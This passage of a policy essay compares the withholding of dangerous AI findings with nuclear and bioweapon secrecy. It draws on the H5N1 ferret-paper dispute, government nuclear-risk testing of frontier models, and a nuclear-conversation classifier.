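Computing power is the obvious candidate for a scarce material in AI. Training a leading model takes enormous numbers of advanced chips, which few companies can make, and the United States has restricted their export to China since 2022. The cost of training is presumably one reason a diffusion lag exists. Learning that a model can write software attacks does not give someone the chips to train another.

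The comparison fails once training is finished. Every bomb needs its own plutonium, but a trained model can be copied for almost nothing, without repeating the training. After Z.ai released GLM-5.3 for download, a criminal group needed only enough chips to run it, which costs far less than training it.

Developers also learn to train equally capable models with less computing power, whereas better physics books do not much reduce the plutonium a bomb needs. Ordinary companies rent the same chips to run shops and hospitals, so a government cannot treat everyone who wants them as a suspect. Export controls on chips may lengthen the lag, but Z.ai stayed close to the leading American models despite them.

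A scarcity of computing power protects a withheld AI finding mainly while every model with that ability stays on its developer's own servers. The scarcity of fissile material would still limit nuclear weapons even if someone published every design. This is the largest difference between the two cases, so the fact that the number of nuclear powers has long stayed small is weak evidence of what would happen if an AI company's secrets came out.

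### The bird-flu papers

Viruses copy themselves, so in biology too the material is scarce only until somebody has the first sample. In 2011, Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each produced a form of the H5N1 bird-flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. Researchers use ferrets to study how influenza might behave in people. H5N1 had rarely spread between people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

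The US government had helped fund the work and asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review both papers. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board could only advise, but the journals agreed to wait while officials looked for a way to give the full papers to people who needed them.

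The board was trying to separate the fact that a capability existed from the instructions for reproducing it. That fact was already public because Fouchier had described his result at a conference in September, and the dispute soon led newspapers around the world to report it.

Those who wanted the methods withheld argued that a pandemic could kill millions and that the world could not make enough vaccine in time. They added that few readers needed the methods and that publication could not be undone. Scientists who favoured full publication replied that health officials could compare viruses from poultry with the altered ones and get earlier warning of a dangerous change, and that the details might help in preparing vaccines. Some thought a capable laboratory could repeat the work without the published methods, and others objected to keeping results from countries that had supplied samples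 of the virus.

The plan for restricted access would have been hard to carry out. Officials would have had to choose recipients from among researchers and health agencies around the world, then stop hundreds of them from passing the papers on. Freedom-of-information and export laws added to the difficulty. In February 2012 experts at a World Health Organization meeting recognised these problems and favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

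At the end of March the board considered revised versions and changed its advice. It supported full publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and of Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The revised papers explained the experiments and their value for public health more clearly, and made clear that Fouchier's ferrets had not died after catching the virus through the air. The majority judged that the papers would not immediately enable misuse. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May. *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government had required him to obtain an export licence for the manuscript and then granted it.

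The methods appeared in print less than a year after submission. Nobody is known to have used them to cause harm since, perhaps partly because the work requires skill and equipment. That record is weaker evidence about readers who have an AI model to explain why an experiment failed.

A developer with a dangerous biological finding can learn from the board's difficulty that redaction works best when the people who need the full version can already receive it legally and securely, as the security staff of nuclear plants can. For a transcript about growing a virus, those people might be a few safeguard designers, government scientists and suppliers of synthetic DNA. They are far fewer than the world's influenza researchers, but somebody has to list them before the finding is made.

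Since 2012 the US government has relied more on controlling which experiments it pays for than on censoring the results. It introduced a review of risky research in March of that year, paused funding for some work on influenza and two other viruses in 2014, and lifted the pause in 2017. The present policy comes from an executive order of 5 May 2025, which required agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research", broadly meaning work that could make a pathogen more harmful or transmissible, until a new policy was in place. The order also stopped funding for such work in countries of concern, including China, and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 oversight policy, a deadline the office missed. Funding rules would have little effect on AI companies, which pay for their own tests.

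### Nuclear tests of AI models

One group of AI findings already falls under the old nuclear secrecy law. The Department of Energy's *AI* says the department leads the government's testing of frontier models for nuclear risks through its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency in charge of the country's nuclear weapons. *Memorandum on Advancing the United States*, a presidential memorandum of October 2024, directed the department to develop the ability to run such tests using Restricted Data and classified threat information.

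The agency had already been testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in a top-secret setting since April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Firstpost reported that Anthropic had disclosed no findings from the pilot. Detailed results would have to show which of the model's answers were right, and a right answer about weapon design may be Restricted Data. Anthropic might therefore break the law by publishing the full results, whatever its own policy on redaction, and the law sets no date after which publishing them would become legal.

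A company that tests its model without government secrets can publish more about the results but knows less when judging them. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) reported that the model could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear weapon. But OpenAI had used no classified information or Restricted Data, and acknowledged that this limited its ability to assess certain steps. Testers without that information may be unable to tell a correct answer from a plausible mistake.

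The partnership also produced a partial fix. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public private partnership* describes a classifier that the company and the government built to sort nuclear conversations into worrying and harmless ones. It was right 96% of the time in preliminary testing, and Anthropic now runs it on conversations with Claude. The agency could not share its classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' data, so they used example prompts from the agency to generate hundreds of artificial test cases, according to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*.

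A party with the full knowledge helped the developer improve a safeguard without publishing the finding. This is better than redacting text that only the company has read, but the public still has to trust that the artificial cases resemble what a real attacker would ask, and the classifier does not protect models that people run on their own computers.

The law might cover more than the tests do. Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* argues that a model which gives instructions for a nuclear bomb may be communicating Restricted Data, even if it assembled them from public sources, and that officials could subpoena the developer to examine the model's outputs. The paper relies on the *Progressive* case, which is a weak precedent because the injunction was only preliminary and did not remain in force. As Warren read the act, the offence also requires reason to believe that the data will harm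 the United States or benefit a foreign nation. A developer could plausibly deny having such reason until a government tester told it what its model had produced.

No statute makes biological or software knowledge secret from the moment it is created, as one does for nuclear weapons. The government already held most nuclear weapons secrets when it wrote that law, but university scientists and private companies hold much of what a biological secrecy act would have to cover. Officials would have to tell all of them which subjects they could no longer discuss, which would be hard to do without publishing a fairly detailed list.
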